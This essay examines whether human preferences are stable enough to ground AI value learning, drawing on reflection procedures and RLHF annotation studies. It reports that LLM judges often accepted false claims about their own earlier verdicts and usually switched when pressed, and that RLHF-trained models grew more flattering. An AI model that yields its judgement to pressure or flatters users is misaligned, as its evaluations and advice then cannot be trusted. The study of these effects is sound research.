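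Kahan and Ellen Peters disputed an early report that this finding had failed to replicate. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans, so the claim that ability makes bias worse now looks doubtful. The study also doesn't suggest that ability reduces bias, so an AI that imagined people thinking faster couldn't assume they would become fairer.

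### Two paths for Anna

Suppose Anna will read two arguments. Argument X is that $50 does far more for someone in poverty than for her. Argument Y is that she has a right to her own life and doesn't owe strangers all her spare money. Her leaning is a number, positive when she favours giving and negative when she favours keeping the money. Either argument alone would move her 4 points towards its side, but she looks for flaws in whichever she reads second, so that one moves her only 2.

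If Anna starts undecided and hears X first, she ends at 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 and endorses giving. If she hears Y first, she ends at 0 − 4 + 2 = −2 and endorses keeping. Both versions of Anna have heard the same arguments, so giving her full information doesn't settle which version to follow. Her mood at the start also affects the result.

| Where she starts | Hears X first | Hears Y first |
|---|---|---|
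| Calm (3) | Gives (5) | Gives (1) |
| Undecided (0) | Gives (2) | Keeps (−2) |
| Stressed (−3) | Keeps (−1) | Keeps (−5) |

The order decides the outcome only if she starts between −2 and 2. To get one answer for every case, a procedure has to specify both her starting mood and the order. Railton foresaw part of this. He suggested we could work out what A+ wants by changing A's beliefs a little at a time, if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he called a big "if".

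The procedure also needs a stopping rule. Suppose each argument counts half as much as the one before. Anna has heard X and then Y and stands at 2. She then hears an argument that governments, not individuals, should relieve poverty. It would have moved her 12 towards keeping the money if she had heard it first, but now it moves her 3, to −1. She gives if the procedure stops after two arguments and keeps the money if it stops after three.

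Waiting until Anna's view stops changing is a natural rule, but her view may stop changing only because she has become stubborn. Suppose she hears equally strong arguments, and each moves her half as far as the one before. If the first moves her by 4, all the later ones together can move her by less than 4 (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …), so they can never overturn it, and her view will settle on the side of whoever spoke first.

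The procedure must also say which changes count as corruption. Suppose Anna stands at −2 after hearing Y and then X. A fundraiser then shows her photographs of a hungry child, which move her to 1. The photographs may help her picture the facts vividly, as Brandt wanted people to do, or they may be emotional pressure. One possible test, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the same technique could have persuaded her of anything. But this test would also count ordinary attachments as corruption, since people who love their home town would have loved another if they had grown up there.

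Designers could fix all four settings and get the same answer about Anna every time. The procedure would then look reliable, even though the answer could easily have been different. In Yudkowsky's terms, the spread would be zero only because the AI had looked at a single path. Designers could test the procedure more fairly by varying the mood, the order and the length of reflection, and reporting how often each answer came up.

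### What reflection can still do

Some conclusions don't depend on a person's mood or the order in which they learn the facts. Lonnie should avoid milk regardless, and Anna would stop giving to a fraudulent charity no matter when or how she found out about the fraud.

Deliberation can also make choices more consistent. In a 2022 study, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had picked could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. This suggests that people see at least some inconsistencies as mistakes. But there may be several ways to become consistent. The stamp collector, for example, could break her cycle at any of three points.

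Discussion can also make a group's preferences more consistent. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues studied deliberative polls, in which citizens read briefing material and discuss an issue before giving their opinions again. Afterwards their rankings of the options came closer to fitting on one shared scale, like the one from left to right in politics, especially on issues that had received little public attention. If everyone's ranking fits such a scale, majority votes can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But people who agree on the scale can still disagree about what to do, and CEV needs agreement on what to do before it acts.

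Thinking about reasons can also make choices worse. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1993 that students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't. Wilson attributed this to people focusing on whatever is easy to put into words. This was one small experiment, but it is a reason to check whether people stay satisfied with the conclusions they reach by reflecting, as well as whether those conclusions are consistent.

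When very different paths lead to the same conclusion, the agreement is useful evidence. A thousand simulations of Anna that all start calm and hear X first will agree because they share those conditions. If simulations with varied starting points all reject the fraudulent charity, the assistant can safely block the payment. If 60% of them favour giving and 40% favour dinner, it has learned that she could go either way, and a slim majority is a poor reason to overrule what she wants that evening. It could ask her, choose something she can reverse, or split the money.

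Yudkowsky's preference for warnings over commands fits this use of reflection. Most versions of Anna might object to signing away her income for life, even if they disagree about this month's $50. An assistant that checked for such objections would need less agreement among those versions, and less confidence in any one picture of her ideal self, than one that tried to calculate the best use of every dollar.

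One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that an argument some people make for deferring to reflection holds only for those whose values are still unsettled. The argument is that they lose nothing by deferring, because if all the paths of reflection converge, they will learn something important, and if they don't, no answer was better than any other. But if Anna has already thought hard about giving and is sure that she wants to, she could lose something she cares about by deferring to a procedure that might change her mind.

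## Unstable judgements in the training of language models

Developers of language models already infer people's values from their judgements, on a large scale and without the reflection that Railton or Yudkowsky had in mind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

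### From comparisons to a reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If people pick A 75% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

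The formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of a single scale of quality. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators pick A, which gives a gap of about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all of them slightly prefer A, 60 love it and 40 hate it, or none of them cares and A was on the side of the screen where people tend to click. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, complain that researchers debate how to combine annotators' preferences without first checking whether those preferences exist.

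### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu's preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026) adapted the face-swapping trick to this kind of work. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic, an AI company, had collected for RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked why they had picked it. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

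People said something was wrong in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu argues that the labels used in RLHF are therefore unstable, and that people who notice a swap but don't object corrupt the training data as much as people who miss it. This doesn't follow, because the annotators chose an answer before the swap, and a developer would record that choice. Those who didn't object either remembered their choice poorly or didn't bother to speak up. Someone can pick the more accurate of two answers and forget a moment later which one it was. They might also remember poorly because they hardly read the answers, which would make their labels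 bad, but the swap doesn't show which happened.

Some of Wu's other results suggest that the labels do mean something. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked, and in 21% their reasons fitted the answer on the screen. In most of the rest, the reasons were too vague to match to either answer. Nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

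The page design also made swaps easier to miss than they would be in professional annotation software, which often keeps both answers in view. The sample was small, and 11 people made all 18 detections, so the true detection rate is less certain than 200 trials would suggest. Language models did most of the work of classifying the reasons.

More worryingly, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. If two people each independently pick the better answer with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 56.1% implies that q is about 0.67, so each person would be wrong about a third of the time. But people might also have disagreed because they like different things.

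### Language models as judges

Developers could replace annotators with language models. Wu asked 15 models to compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Being able to reread their earlier reasoning helped some models a great deal. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim without their reasoning.

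Wu also told the models, without misreporting their choice, that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid data, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91.4%. This is a good reason not to argue with a model about its verdict, but a developer who collects one verdict per pair would never argue with it. Developers have also released stronger models since.

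Other evidence is more directly about using models as judges. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the part of each of their 530 participants. It recovered the group's overall ranking of four systems, but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' answers can depend on the form of the question, and notes that nobody has yet run the same test on people to see whether they are more or less consistent than models.

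### How much bad labels matter

Wu also trained reward models on the Anthropic dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. This margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed in a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed in a model with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, fell only slightly at first. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

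Under the Bradley–Terry formula, noisier labels should produce a smaller margin between two answers' scores. Suppose annotators pick A over B 90% of the time, which gives a margin of ln 9, or about 2.20. Reversing 20% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and more than halves the margin, to 1.05, but A still scores higher. A halved margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model ranks answers much worse.

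Wu did find some practical damage. When a corrupted reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers, having more answers to choose from helped less as corruption increased, and didn't help at all at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%. Wu takes this as a warning, because people are least sure about close pairs. But an annotator who guesses on these pairs will reverse only about half of the labels, whereas the experiment reversed all of them.

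### The same annotator, asked again

A researcher can find out whether a label is unstable only by asking the same person about the same pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The formula for two people's agreement gives roughly this rate for someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time.

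People can be more consistent when they judge something closer to a matter of fact. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated them again later with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and their two ratings never differed by more than one point.

Some of the change in people's answers probably comes from a change in how they decide, rather than from noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) follows 404 people who made moral choices in at least three sessions. Models fitted to each person's choices differed more when the sessions were further apart. Random slips alone would make two sessions disagree equally often, however far apart they were.

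Ghafouri and colleagues found more dramatic cases in existing datasets, including one annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They think such people had no opinion and answered because someone asked. That seems likely for a greeting, but the annotators usually saw several replies together, so the same reply may have looked better beside weaker ones. The researchers also chose this case from replies that had received clearly different scores, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

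In another dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of people's ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests about interfering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But one of the requests asked how to maximise power output, so a reader could have thought its purpose was less sinister.

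### Wording, display and taste

How a question is presented can affect which answer people prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some people saw how many points each route had earned so far, and others saw how far it fell short of the best possible play. Each group was more likely to prefer the route that did better on the measure it saw, although everyone had learned the same rules.

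Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect. People who were asked which route had "better immediate outcomes" paid slightly more attention to points already earned than people who were asked which route they preferred. Asking which route showed better decision-making made no clear difference. These results are weak evidence because each group had only nine people, and judging routes in a driving game may not resemble judging text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people who knew they were training an AI overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should follow, so they gave their professed values when the developer expected their preferences.

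Disagreement between annotators also follows patterns. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons. Annotators clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers traced most of a sample of these disagreements to matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be, or to ambiguous prompts. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace would make a better gift, some annotators preferred a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one.

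Standard reward models favoured one answer almost as strongly when people disagreed as when everybody agreed. Zhang and colleagues got better results by predicting a range of scores for each answer, which shows where people are likely to differ. A language model could then ask the user how much detail they want.

### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Developers can reasonably hope that random errors will cancel out. If each annotator picks the better answer 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 annotators will be right about 98% of the time. But suppose all the annotators are biased towards long answers, so that each picks the better answer only 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. The majority will then be wrong about 98% of the time on those pairs, and adding annotators will make it wrong more often. Most developers don't ask 101 people about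 each pair, but a reward model has much the same problem when it learns from many similar pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common extension that allows for unreliable annotators by multiplying the gap between two answers' scores by a separate reliability, β_j, for each annotator j. A low β_j makes that annotator's choices count as closer to guesses. But a positive β_j can't change which answer the model predicts the annotator will prefer, so a bias that all annotators share still ends up in the scores.

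Kirk and colleagues found effects of this kind when they trained models on people's ratings. Participants preferred the resulting models, but they were also wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Anna might well prefer an assistant that tells her she has earned her dinner. Whether that counts as a bias depends on whether she values the comfort or would rather hear the truth, and we can't tell which from her ratings alone.

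Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent annotators rate requests as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is not noise that can safely be ignored. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings. Removing inconsistent annotators could then remove lenient ones, whose values are no less real.

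### Aligning with norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would respond that RLHF learns the wrong thing. They reject the idea that an AI serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible, or serves many people by maximising some total of their satisfaction. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a score leaves out those reasons. They also object that RLHF mixes up judgements about whether an answer follows a rule with judgements about which answer is better overall. For example, an annotator may think that an answer breaks a rule against giving medical advice and still prefer it overall.

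They propose that each AI follow norms suited to its role, which everyone affected would negotiate and agree on. A tutor and a personal assistant would have different standards. People with conflicting values can still agree on what each job requires. Anna's assistant might have to give her honest information, keep within her budget and never pressure her into a donation. It could follow all three rules without knowing whether she really prefers charity or dinner.

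An obvious objection is that developers must get these norms from the same people, whose judgements are unstable. Someone who rates the same answer differently on different days may also be inconsistent about what a good assistant should do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation (2026)* distinguishes treating annotators as stand-ins for the designers, as evidence about what is right, and as authorities. Inconsistent answers are weak evidence under the second model, while under the third someone has to decide which of an annotator's conflicting answers has authority. Negotiating norms raises the same question.

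Norms might still be steadier than comparisons. Kirk and colleagues' participants had written a few sentences about how AI should behave when they first took part, two years before the new experiment. One could test this by asking them to write their principles again from scratch and checking whether these had changed less than their choices between answers. Showing them their old sentences and asking if they still agreed would be a weaker test, since 69% of participants in the Swedish clipboard experiment accepted at least one moral opinion that was the reverse of their own.

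Norms do have the advantage that a group can discuss a short list of rules at length and in public, which it can't do for hundreds of thousands of comparisons. People can then object to a carelessly proposed rule. But a good personal assistant presumably has to do what its user wants, within limits, so norms for that role still depend on the user's preferences. Agreed norms can require Anna's assistant to be honest about the $50 without specifying how to spend the money.

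### Better ways to ask

Repeating questions is the most direct way to measure random error, and can also reduce it. If someone picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 90% of the time. Asking every question three times is expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of them to find out where people are unreliable. They admit that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting labels this way produces better reward models. Repetition also doesn't reveal consistent biases, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will look perfectly reliable.

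Recording confidence takes less effort, since it adds only one click. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stuck with 73.9% of the preferences they had marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then kept only the strong preferences, and their reward model predicted 72.8% of them, but this doesn't show how well it would do on closer pairs. Confidence is also a poor guide to how much the question affected the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students felt about as strongly about the preferences they later reversed as about the ones they kept.

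Wu suggests making annotators state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. The evidence for deliberation is the weakest of the three. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people were slightly less consistent on choices they took longer over, though they may have taken longer because they were torn. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares scoring answers against explicit criteria with choosing the better one. Scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes, compared with 1.92 for choosing, and was worse at identifying the higher-quality answers. Extra time could still help annotators check facts, but these studies did not isolate that effect.

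A shared bias needs a different remedy. If people favour whichever answer is on the left, developers can randomise the positions, which turns the bias into random error that averages out. They can limit the effect of length by comparing answers of similar length. But randomising positions can't separate flattery from the rest of an answer, so developers have to decide whether people's liking for flattery should count.
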